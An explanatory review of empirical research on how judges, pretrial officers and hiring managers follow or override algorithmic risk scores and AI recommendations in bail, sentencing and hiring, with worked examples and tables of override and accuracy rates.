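In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior approves a proposal without checking it because the person who made it knows more than she does. Kentucky's recommendation, however, influenced judges even though it was based on risk levels they could already hear. Albright attributes this to liability, since a visible mistake harms a judge less if she followed a recommendation.

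She assumes that judges care about blame. Lenient bail looks like a mistake if the defendant then commits a crime. Money bail is safer for the judge. If the defendant pays and then commits a crime, the judge's strictness looks justified, and if he stays in jail, nobody learns what he would have done. Jailing people still has some downside for the judge.

Suppose a hypothetical defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct under lenient bail and a 50 percent chance of staying in jail under money bail, because he may not be able to pay. The judge assigns a loss of 10 units to a visible mistake and 3 to jailing someone. Her expected loss is 2 (0.2 × 10) under lenient bail and 1.5 (0.5 × 3) under money bail, so she sets money bail. If the state recommends lenient bail, she can point to the recommendation if he commits misconduct, which reduces her loss from a mistake to 6. The expected loss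 from lenient bail falls to 1.2 (0.2 × 6), so she chooses it, although her estimate of the risk has not changed.

Albright tests this account against one alternative, that recommendations matter only because they convey predictions. Judges who already had the predictions still changed their decisions when recommendations were added, which contradicts that alternative. But other explanations also fit the rise in lenient bail.

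Judges may have used the recommendation to interpret the risk label. "Moderate risk" could mean a 10 percent chance of misconduct or a 40 percent chance, and a judge might have inferred from the recommendation that the state's experts considered the risk low enough for release. This could explain some of the effect near the threshold, but it is a poor explanation for the effect on misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors, because judges would have recognized them as low risk without help.

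Judges may also have complied because they saw the recommendation as the legislature's wish, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason. The Kentucky data cannot distinguish these motives from fear of blame. A better test would compare judges who faced an election soon with judges who had years left in their terms. If judges complied out of fear of blame, recommendations should have influenced the first group more.

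Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for his removal after a defendant freed on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics noted that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. These cases make the motive plausible but do not show how strong it was in Kentucky. Stevenson's finding is also hard to reconcile with the liability explanation, because the recommendation's effect faded while it remained in force. Perhaps judges discovered that overriding it did them no harm, but then the explanation would apply mainly to the law's first years.

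### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

If judges override a recommendation because they have private information, their discretion should reduce misconduct. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk score. Judges there responded to the recommendations, as releases dropped sharply at the score where the advice changed from release to detention. But they also often overrode the advice, for both high-risk and low-risk defendants.

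A judge who releases 80 percent of defendants will usually see more misconduct than an algorithm that releases 60 percent, even if she predicts better. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For this judge, they ask how much misconduct would follow from releasing the 80 percent of defendants with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she wants a different threshold would match it exactly. Misconduct would be lower than under the algorithm if a judge sees risks it misses, and higher if she misjudges those risks.

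The algorithm would release some defendants whom the judge kept in jail, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers fill this gap by looking at how defendants behaved when more lenient judges released them. The court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so all judges see a similar mix of people, and the lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained.

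The researchers start with all defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off. In an invented example, judges who release 80 percent of this group see misconduct from 14 percent of those released, and judges who release 90 percent see it from 15 percent. Extending a straight line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone in the group gives 16 percent, which is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released exactly this group. The researchers repeat the calculation for many cut-offs until they have a comparison for every judge's release rate. The extension is a guess about people whom few judges released, but the researchers got similar results when they drew the line in other ways or calculated a range of possible values instead.

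The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15 percent of the usual rate. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They also differed little in age, politics, experience or how many people they released, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

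To find out whether private information explained the difference, Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. It works like a consistent version of those judges, giving the same decision whenever the record is the same. The better judges outperformed the algorithm trained on their decisions, which suggests that they noticed useful information beyond the record. The worse judges did less well than the algorithm trained on theirs, so whatever they added made their decisions worse.

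The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict it better. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges at 62, so the better group had only about six judges. The researchers allowed for chance when counting them, but a profile based on so few people may not describe good judges elsewhere.

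The test also assumes that judges want as little misconduct as possible at their chosen release rate. The law in this city supports that assumption, since it lets judges consider only what bears on the risk of misconduct. If judges have other aims, the test counts decisions that serve those aims as errors. A judge might predict misconduct perfectly and still release a risky defendant who would lose his job in jail, while detaining a safer one without a job. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent new crimes, and when they analyzed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. Those checks would not show whether judges were also considering a defendant's job or children.

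### A randomized trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a Public Safety Assessment report with a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The assessment uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with local policy to produce the recommendation. The commissioner then chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail.

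*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the trial's cases. The journal version of September 2025 uses the same interim data. The tool produced a recommendation for every case, even when the commissioner didn't see it, so the researchers could measure agreement both with and without the report. Decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without the report and 75.5 percent with it, so showing the report raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, plus or minus roughly 4.

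In the trial's table, judges who did not receive the recommendations still made decisions that matched them 70 percent of the time, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 70 percent as the rate for judges who did receive the recommendations, but the two rates are easy to confuse.

The tool also changed which defendants had to post cash bail more than it changed how many did. Commissioners imposed cash bail in 25 percent of cases without the report and 26 percent with it. Among defendants for whom the tool recommended cash bail, the share who got it rose from 43 to 52 percent. Among those for whom it recommended a signature bond, the share who had to post cash fell from 15 to 11 percent. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so an evaluator who looked only at the total use of cash bail would have concluded that commissioners ignored the tool.

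A recommendation might matter in a case like one reported by PBS Wisconsin. The prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond for a man with three pending misdemeanor cases, and the defense asked for a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". He might have made the same decision without it. The prosecution and defense also received the assessment report, so some of the 5.6 points may reflect changes in the lawyers' arguments rather than in how commissioners weighed the score.

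Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the recommendations made decisions more accurate. A commissioner can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed a crime on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second error directly, but the lottery makes the two halves alike, so the share of defendants who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be the same in both. If the share who received a signature bond and committed no crime was two points lower with the tool, the share given unnecessary cash bail must have been two points higher. The researchers found no significant change in either error.

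The researchers then compared the commissioners with the tool on its own. Because the tool never decided a case alone, they could calculate only a range for its performance, but the range showed that it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. Commissioners working alone did better than the tool if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the data did not show which did better. When the researchers gave Llama 3, a now outdated language model, the same facts and asked it to decide, it was also harsher than the commissioners.

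This result does not necessarily contradict the mid-Atlantic study, in which the algorithm beat most judges, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm each judge's release rate, so only the quality of its ranking mattered. In Dane County, the tool used its own threshold and recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, while commissioners working alone imposed it on 25 percent. At that threshold, even a tool that ranked defendants as well as the commissioners did would have produced more unnecessary cash bail. The Dane County result is therefore evidence against letting the tool's recommendations decide cases, but weaker evidence about whether the commissioners predict better than the tool.

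The tool may have predicted poorly as well. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found that defendants with very different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. It also confirmed that the tool changed decisions. For instance, when defendants scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners granted signature bonds to 45 percent of them with the tool's report and 58 percent without it. Yet the rearrest rate was 28 percent with the tool and 27 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

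Danser and colleagues suspect that bail made little difference to how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would have misbehaved on a signature bond but not under cash bail. If so, even a perfect recommendation could not have prevented much crime by changing who had to post cash bail.

The county ended randomization before these findings were available. In a memo to interested parties, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that all eligible defendants in custody would have a PSA report at their first hearing from January 3, 2020, four years before the final report appeared.

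### How much of the decision moved

A sister trial in four Utah counties makes it possible to compare the same tool in very different courts. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report decisions in 9,855 first-arrest cases. Utah's judges decided from paper files, with no hearing and no lawyers' arguments, and were much harsher than the tool. Without seeing its recommendation, they set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7 percent of all cases, compared with 46.1 percent when they saw it. The full set of matches and overrides can be worked out from the trial's table:

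| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched, recommendation hidden | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Decisions that matched, recommendation shown | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Influence | 5.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Override rate, all recommendations shown | 24.5% | 51.7% |

Utah's judges overrode the tool twice as often as Dane County's commissioners, but it influenced both groups by about the same amount. Most of the difference in override rates reflects how far each court's views were from the tool's recommendations before seeing them.

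In Utah, recommendations to release influenced judges, who released 28 percent of the defendants concerned when they saw the recommendation and 20 percent when they didn't. Recommendations against release had almost no effect, probably because judges already set cash bail for 85 percent of those defendants. Dane County's more lenient commissioners seem to have responded more to the harsh recommendations, although the interim data include too few cases to be sure. In both places, the tool had the most room to change decisions where its recommendations differed from what the court usually did.

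Kentucky fits the same pattern, with a larger effect. All of its recommendations were for lenient bail, and its judges had been strict. Lenient bail rose 15 points from a base of 31 percent, which implies that judges granted it in roughly 46 percent of the cases where the state recommended it. They still overrode more than half of the recommendations, but the law had changed about 15 decisions in every 100 low- and moderate-risk cases. It may have had more effect than the Dane County and Utah tools because it carried the legislature's authority or because it asked judges to give a reason for overriding, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

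In the courts where researchers could measure influence, the recommendations changed a minority of decisions, averaged over all cases, so judges kept most of the real authority over bail. Authority over the changed decisions went to whoever had written the rule, which in Kentucky was the legislature. The mid-Atlantic study does not measure how much authority moved, but it finds that most judges used the authority they kept to make worse decisions, by the law's standard, than the algorithm would have made at the same release rate.

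## Finding out why people deviate: sentencing and court staff

A judge may reject a recommendation because she thinks the prediction is wrong, or because she accepts the prediction but has different goals from the tool's designers. The second reason matters more in sentencing than in bail decisions, because a judge setting bail is supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, while a sentencing judge may also consider how much punishment the offender deserves and how prison would affect him.

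### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. Lawmakers needed to free prison beds to avoid what *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal Judicature, calls a fiscal "collapse" of the prison system. They aimed to divert 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison and told a new sentencing commission to develop a tool for selecting them. Courts across the state began using it in July 2002.

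The tool covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for facts such as age, employment and criminal record to predict whether the person would be convicted of another felony within three years. If the total fell below a threshold, the officer or prosecutor ticked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The alternative was usually probation, though someone facing prison could get a shorter jail term instead. Judges could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because both the ordinary sentence and the alternative complied with the guidelines.

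Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the tool changed sentences but brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Their 2019 draft supports the first finding by comparing defendants on either side of the cutoff for the tick, much as Albright did in Kentucky. Those who scored just low enough to get the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

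This comparison would be invalid if officials had manipulated scores to put particular defendants below the threshold. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of that. Scores did not bunch just below the threshold, and defendants on either side were similar in age, race and criminal record. They also acknowledge that "the judge" is shorthand. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while negotiating, so some of the score's influence was on the plea bargain that the judge later approved.

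Judges followed only 44 percent of the recommendations to divert, and they diverted 16 percent of defendants who had no such recommendation. The gap between those figures does not measure how much the recommendations influenced judges, because the two groups had different records and judges would have treated them differently even without the recommendations.

Total incarceration stayed the same because sentences fell by roughly 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. Judges apparently took an empty box as a reason to be harsher, although the commission had designed the tool only to recommend leniency. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, had treated high-risk defendants much as before.

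A separate Virginia tool for sex offenders had the opposite design and could only raise the maximum recommended sentence. After Virginia adopted it, sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from blame for being lenient, which is similar to the liability explanation for Kentucky's bail decisions.

Judges also relied on the nonviolent tool less as time passed. The jump in sentences at the threshold was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who were diverted fell gradually from 45–50 percent to 35–40 percent. Perhaps the effect of the training faded, or judges found the score uninformative. The score predicted reoffending only weakly. According to the *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article, a randomly chosen defendant who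 reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A more complex model with many more inputs reached only 59 percent.

### The weight of youth

Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous incarcerations as an adult added only nine. The weight on age makes sense for a tool that predicts reoffending, because young people reoffend more. But courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the view that young people are more impulsive and less to blame.

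Virginia's judges kept to the tradition of treating young defendants more leniently. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same guideline recommendation, those under 23 received sentences about a quarter shorter than older defendants did. To check whether judges had seen risks that the tool missed, Stevenson and Doleac built another risk score from a fuller set of records. Adjusting for it left the age gap almost unchanged.

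That check can't capture what a judge learns in the courtroom, such as whether a 20-year-old has a family willing to take him in. Such knowledge could justify leniency toward particular defendants, but it would justify leniency toward young defendants as a group only if the tool overstated their risk in general. Judges might also have underestimated how often young people reoffend, which would be a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac think this unlikely because the law has long and openly favored leniency for the young. Every state has a separate justice system for juveniles, and several have moved to raise its age limit.

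To see how much this leniency mattered, the researchers simulated sentencing as if judges had always followed the tool. In the simulation, every defendant below the threshold avoided incarceration, and everyone above it got a sentence based only on the risk score and the guidelines, so age could count only through the score. The researchers then compared how incarceration changed for young and older defendants after the tool was introduced, using defendants the tool did not cover to account for other trends.

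| | Rise in young defendants' incarceration, relative to older defendants |
|---|---|
| What happened | About 4 points |
| Full compliance, 2019 draft | About 15 points |
| Full compliance, alternative definitions in the appendix | 8 to 16 points |

Judges therefore prevented at least about half, and perhaps nearly three quarters, of the increase that the tool would have produced. But they also sent many older, low-risk defendants to jail or prison although the tool had recommended against it. In three of the four simulations in the appendix, full compliance with the tool would have lowered incarceration among eligible defendants by 7 to 19 points. In the fourth, it would have raised incarceration by 5 points.

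Even the 4-point rise may have been more than judges intended. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) summarizes an argument by Stevenson and Slobogin that a judge who doesn't know what went into a bad risk label may take it as a sign of bad character, when the main reason for it is the defendant's age. She would then be punishing the defendant for being young without knowing it. In Virginia, only 29 percent of surveyed judges said they were "very familiar" with the tool.

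### Whether a deviation is a mistake

Suppose a judge imprisons older defendants when their chance of reoffending exceeds 25 percent, but imprisons those under 23 only when it exceeds 35 percent. She diverts a 20-year-old whose risk is 30 percent and imprisons a 40-year-old whose risk is 27 percent. A researcher who ranks defendants by risk alone will conclude that the judge imprisoned the wrong defendant, even if she estimated both risks perfectly.

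Stevenson and Doleac expect judges' reluctance to lock up young people to affect bail decisions too, and they argue that earlier studies may therefore have overstated judges' prediction errors. The judge-by-judge accuracy test in the mid-Atlantic city is less open to this objection, because it gave similar results within age groups.

The problem with this defense of judges is that an observer can attribute an aim to almost any pattern of deviations. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) interprets the Virginia study as evidence that judges considered more than the risk of reoffending, and lists age, gender and race as examples. But the discretion that allowed judges to be lenient with young defendants also allowed them to give Black defendants sentences 12 to 15 percent longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score and guideline recommendation. Few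 people would accept that racial gap as a legitimate difference in aims.

A tool's aim is open to inspection. Anyone who reads Virginia's scoring sheet can see the 13 points for being under 30 and object to them. A judge's private rule becomes visible only when researchers collect thousands of judges' decisions, and even then they may not be able to tell whether it reflects principle or prejudice. There is a stronger case that a deviation serves a legitimate aim if the law recognizes the aim, the judge is willing to state it, and she applies it to everyone it covers. Leniency for youth does well on the first condition. Sentencing records rarely contain enough about judges' reasons to check the other two, so researchers have also asked the judges.

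### Judges who ignore scores and judges who cite them

In a statewide survey of Virginia judges, about half said they always or almost always considered the tool's results when sentencing drug and property offenders, while 38 percent said they relied primarily on their own experience. "I also don't go to psychics," said one judge who paid little attention to the tool (quoted in Stevenson and Doleac).

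Judges may also deviate because they have nowhere to send a defendant, even when they agree that he is low-risk and want to divert him. In the survey, about seven in ten judges said their area had too few alternatives to incarceration, such as drug treatment. Judges were also more likely to divert low-risk defendants where such programs existed. A decision made for lack of alternatives will look like a rejection of the tool, although opening a clinic might do more to change it than improving the model would.

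In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) found Pennsylvania judges who almost completely ignored a sentencing tool. She interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and current and former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Judges called the tool "useless" and "a non-thing". Even judges who strongly supported risk assessment were critical of this tool, so distrust of algorithms doesn't explain why judges ignored it.

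Its history offers a better explanation. An early version showed the judge a defendant's risk score and how it compared with other people's. More than 100 people and organizations testified about the tool, mostly against it, and many warned of racial bias. In response, the commission removed the most controversial parts. When the tool went into use in July 2020, the judge saw only a small text box, which read "Additional Information" if the defendant was low- or high-risk and "NA" otherwise. The first message meant that she was advised to seek more information, typically by ordering a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background, but it did not show whether the risk was low or high.

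Pruss also points to poor communication with judges and to county customs about ordering reports. If judges in a county already order a report in nearly every case, advice to order one can't change much. The commission found in its own early analysis that the tool had no effect on sentencing. Pruss approached 86 judges, and only 17 percent took part. She thinks those who did were probably more familiar with such tools than most judges, which would make widespread neglect of the tool more likely.

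Many of these judges had not considered the tool's recommendation, so they did not override it, though an analyst with only Pennsylvania's records might count each missing report as an override. The judges kept their authority largely because critics and the commission had left so little information in the tool's output.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) describes judges who used scores more, but selectively. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, nearly half of the judges assigned to such hearings there. He also interviewed prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one court. The judges had to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public while imposing the mildest suitable conditions, and withstand political scrutiny. They cited risk scores when the scores helped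 them justify punitive decisions under these pressures.

If a judge has already decided to detain a defendant and then cites his high score, the court's records will show that she agreed with the tool, although it did not affect her decision. The score may still help her by making the decision easier to defend. Over many cases, this could lead judges to make more harsh decisions, in which case the tool would be influencing them. Esthappan's interviews cannot show how often judges cite scores this way or how often doing so makes them harsher. Judges may not know, or may not admit, whether they looked at the score before or after making up their minds. A comparison with cases in which judges see no score, like the one in Dane County, can measure the tool's total effect but cannot show whether judges used the score to justify decisions they had already made.

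### Overrides that happen before the judge sees the case

These studies all concern judges, but pretrial officers handle the risk scores first. They interview defendants, usually in jail, calculate their scores and write the reports that judges receive. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 in Virginia and the rest across 11 states. She also visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed pretrial officers and attended bail hearings.

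Virginia's pretrial tool, which is separate from its sentencing tool, combines a risk level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. Officers may override the recommendation if they give the court a written justification. Under state guidelines, they should not override more than 15 percent of recommendations. Officers can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation in place and adding comments about "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances.

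Officers can also change the result through the inputs. One input is whether the defendant is employed. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week, on or off the books, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Officers also differed on what counted as a history of drug abuse. These differences can arise without any intent to change the result, but one officer described adjusting such answers in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the change if he thought it legitimate.

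Even a missing score can count against a defendant. Pretrial officers in one place suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had refused the interview, to avoid arranging it. Judges may then take the missing score as a sign that the defendant would not cooperate.

Some of the officers' reasons resemble those of Virginia's sentencing judges. In the pretrial tool, danger means a missed court date or a new arrest, but one officer overrode recommendations to release homeless people who used heroin daily because she feared they would die. She was trying to prevent a different harm, not disputing the tool's prediction. Another officer with the same concern might recommend release with counseling, so we can't tell from an officer's aim which way the officer will deviate.

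Other officers were protecting themselves. One recommended against release in rape cases so that nobody could blame his office if the defendant committed another rape. He wanted the judge to overrule him: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". Another agency printed a disclaimer on its reports saying that the recommendations were automatic and did not reflect its staff's opinions. The judge may treat the officer's recommendation as a professional assessment of risk when the officer expected her to correct it, in which case neither has exercised the judgment the other is relying on.

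These early changes can distort the measures of influence. Suppose a tool recommends release for 60 of 100 defendants, officers change ten of those recommendations to detention, and the judge follows every report she receives. Her override rate is zero, but ten decisions depart from the tool's recommendations. If the officers changed the tool's inputs instead, even its stored recommendations would match her decisions perfectly. The threshold comparison would also become unreliable, because some defendants just below the threshold would be there by an officer's choice.

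Riley classifies overrides by whether formal rules govern them, whether they leave a record, who can see them, and whether they break an explicit rule. A written override in Virginia leaves a record that a judge can question, while changing an answer about employment may leave no record. Kentucky limits this kind of discretion by calculating scores in state-run call centers with a tool that needs no interview, but its officers still write reports on defendants' histories that can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation. To find out how much officers change, a court would have to keep every version of the inputs and the recommendation and record who altered them. It would also have to have a second officer independently score a sample of the same defendants.

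## Separating screening from choosing: hiring

Virginia's pretrial officers could change a recommendation before the judge saw it, but the defendant still came before the judge. In hiring, a person or software rejects most applicants before they reach the manager who makes the offer. Screening authority is the power to reject applicants at this stage. An employer can give that power to software without changing the manager's right to choose.

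### Who can end an application

The first stage is sourcing, when an employer decides where to advertise and whom to invite. People who never see the advertisement are excluded, though nobody has rejected them. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the later stages at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies.

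People who apply online receive an "engagement score". Software adds points for a working phone number or email address, for opening the firm's messages and for answering "yes" to them. The score reflects responsiveness more than skill. If it stays below a threshold, nobody contacts the applicant, and no recruiter has to agree with the result. Eligible applicants who walk into one of the firm's offices skip this step and get an interview.

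The interviewer can end the conversation early, for instance because the applicant lives too far away. The next step is a test of language and analytical skills, and applicants who don't finish it go no further. A recruiter then reviews the interview and test scores and decides whether to make an offer. The client company can still drop the applicant after its own checks, and applicants can withdraw at any point. In one group of 13,557 applications, recruiters made 1,179 offers, applicants accepted 1,104 of them, and 763 people started work. A log of the recruiters' final decisions would cover only the applications that passed the earlier stages.

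### Choosing 1 from 20, after software has rejected 480

Suppose an employer gets 500 applications for one job. A model scores them all, and the top 20 go to a manager in alphabetical order, without the scores. She interviews them and hires whomever she likes. Because the model hasn't recommended any of the 20 over the others, her override rate is zero even if she thinks the model is worthless. The screening eliminated the other 480 applicants, or 96 percent, without her involvement.

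The software's influence depends on whom the manager would have hired from all 500 applicants. If she fills 100 such openings and always hires from the shortlist, her override rate is zero. But the software has changed 60 of those hires if her preferred candidate made the shortlist for 40 openings, and only five if her preferred candidate made it for 95.

Few managers would read 500 applications, so "all 500" may be the wrong comparison. If an assistant used to skim them and pass 20 to the manager, then screening authority moved from the assistant to the software, and the manager kept the authority she had before.

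The employer could learn more by including some rejected applicants in the interviews without telling the manager which ones they are. If she interviews 24 people drawn at random from the 480 rejected and would happily hire two of them, about 40 of the 480 would probably have satisfied her. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but override logs don't contain the information needed to make it.

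Some researchers now treat screening and advising as separate arrangements. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,919 participants, distinguished "AI suggests, human decides" from "AI screens first, human decides".

The size of a shortlist is also a poor guide to what the software is doing. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared two ways of screening constructed résumés with language models. In one, a model judged each application in a single step. In the other, an agent for the candidate and an agent for the employer exchanged information first. Even when the two procedures passed similar numbers of applications, they did not pass the same ones, and some applications that passed once failed on a repeat run of the same procedure. The study can't show which procedure picks better workers, but an employer that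 switched procedures and tracked only its pass rate could miss a change in which applicants reach the manager.

### Managers who hire against a test

When hiring managers can see every applicant's score, observers can tell when they depart from the ranking. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced the same job test for low-skilled service work. The exact job is confidential but resembles data entry or call center work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behavior at work. An algorithm built from earlier workers' answers and job performance then rated applicants green (48 percent), yellow (32 percent) or red (20 percent). The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

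The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Testing increased how long new hires stayed by just over 25 percent, or by about 14 percent among workers who had already left. Longer stays matter to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

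Longer tenure shows that the ratings helped, but it doesn't show whether managers were right to go against them. To find out, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for each pairing of a hired applicant with a better-rated applicant who wasn't hired. Suppose a manager has two jobs to fill and ten applicants, of whom five are green, three yellow and two red. She hires one green and one yellow. Four greens are left over, so the yellow hire produces four exceptions. She could have made at most 16, by hiring both reds ahead of the eight better-rated applicants. Her exception rate is 4/16, or 25 percent, close to the actual average of 22 percent. Dividing by the maximum allows a fair comparison between managers with different applicants, since a manager who sees only greens cannot make an exception.

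Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers, though they should have hired better ones if they made exceptions only when they had useful private information. Workers' job tenure was about 6 percent shorter when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. A firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its hires roughly 15 percent longer than one whose managers often did (the 90th).

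This comparison works only if the managers were choosing from similar applicants. In a town with better employers nearby, green applicants may turn the job down, which forces the manager to hire yellows, and her staff may also leave sooner for those employers. The local job market, not her judgment, would then explain both her exceptions and her short-lived hires. The researchers therefore compared managers at the same location and adjusted for local unemployment, the number of applicants, the share hired and the mix of colors. They also averaged each manager's rate over all the months in which she hired, so that one weak batch of greens would have little effect.

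The data do not include job offers, so a yellow hired after every green had declined looks like an exception. The result held in groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where running out of greens is less likely. The researchers also compared workers hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same manager had passed over and who got a job there later. Greens passed over for reds stayed 14 percent longer than those reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4 percent longer than those yellows, and that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

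Tenure is an incomplete measure of a worker's value. Someone may stay for years because no other employer wants them, while a fast, careful worker leaves after four months for a better job. Judged by tenure, a manager who preferred the faster worker would look mistaken. Using tenure also favors the test, which its seller advertises as a way to reduce turnover. For about a quarter of the hires, Hoffman and colleagues could check output per hour, and they found no sign that managers were choosing more productive workers at the expense of tenure. That answers the most obvious objection for this kind of job, where people work alone on one repeated task. It is little evidence about jobs that depend on teamwork or on skills that are hard to measure.

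The firms did not assign discretion at random, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if they had banned exceptions. Some managers may have had useful private information. On average, though, these managers resemble the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who kept the power to override an algorithm and mostly used it badly.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans predicted that people would put in less effort when a machine is more likely to find the answer. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar idea on 181 freelance recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a math test, so he knew which decisions were right. Recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy.

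He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or almost always. He told them how accurate their AI was, and they practiced with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The table adds his estimated effects to the results for recruiters without AI.

| AI's own accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
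|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI made recruiters less attentive and their decisions worse. There is strong evidence that they spent less time: recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 percent AI. But they did not click open significantly less of the applicant's information. The evidence that their decisions were worse is weaker, because the one-point gap in right-or-wrong decisions could easily be chance. The gap is clearer on a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence, but it is only borderline significant.

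"Falling asleep" is also a slightly odd name for the result. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, whereas the weaker AI made recruiters look harder.

Overall, recruiters with the better AI overrode it too often. They rejected about a quarter of its recommendations, and the figures in the table imply that roughly seven in ten of those overrides were wrong. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85 percent of the time instead of 74. A firm with this task would have done best to let the better AI decide. A less accurate AI makes sense only if a person must have the final say and can find out something useful by trying harder. These recruiters couldn't meet the candidates or call a former employer, so the extra ten seconds were unlikely to turn up private information.

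### An AI interviewer and a human decision

At PSG, Jabarian and Henkel tested having AI gather information about applicants while a person made the hiring decision. Between March and June 2025, 67,056 eligible applications were randomly assigned to an interview with a person, a phone interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. After either kind of interview, a recruiter reviewed it along with the applicant's test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

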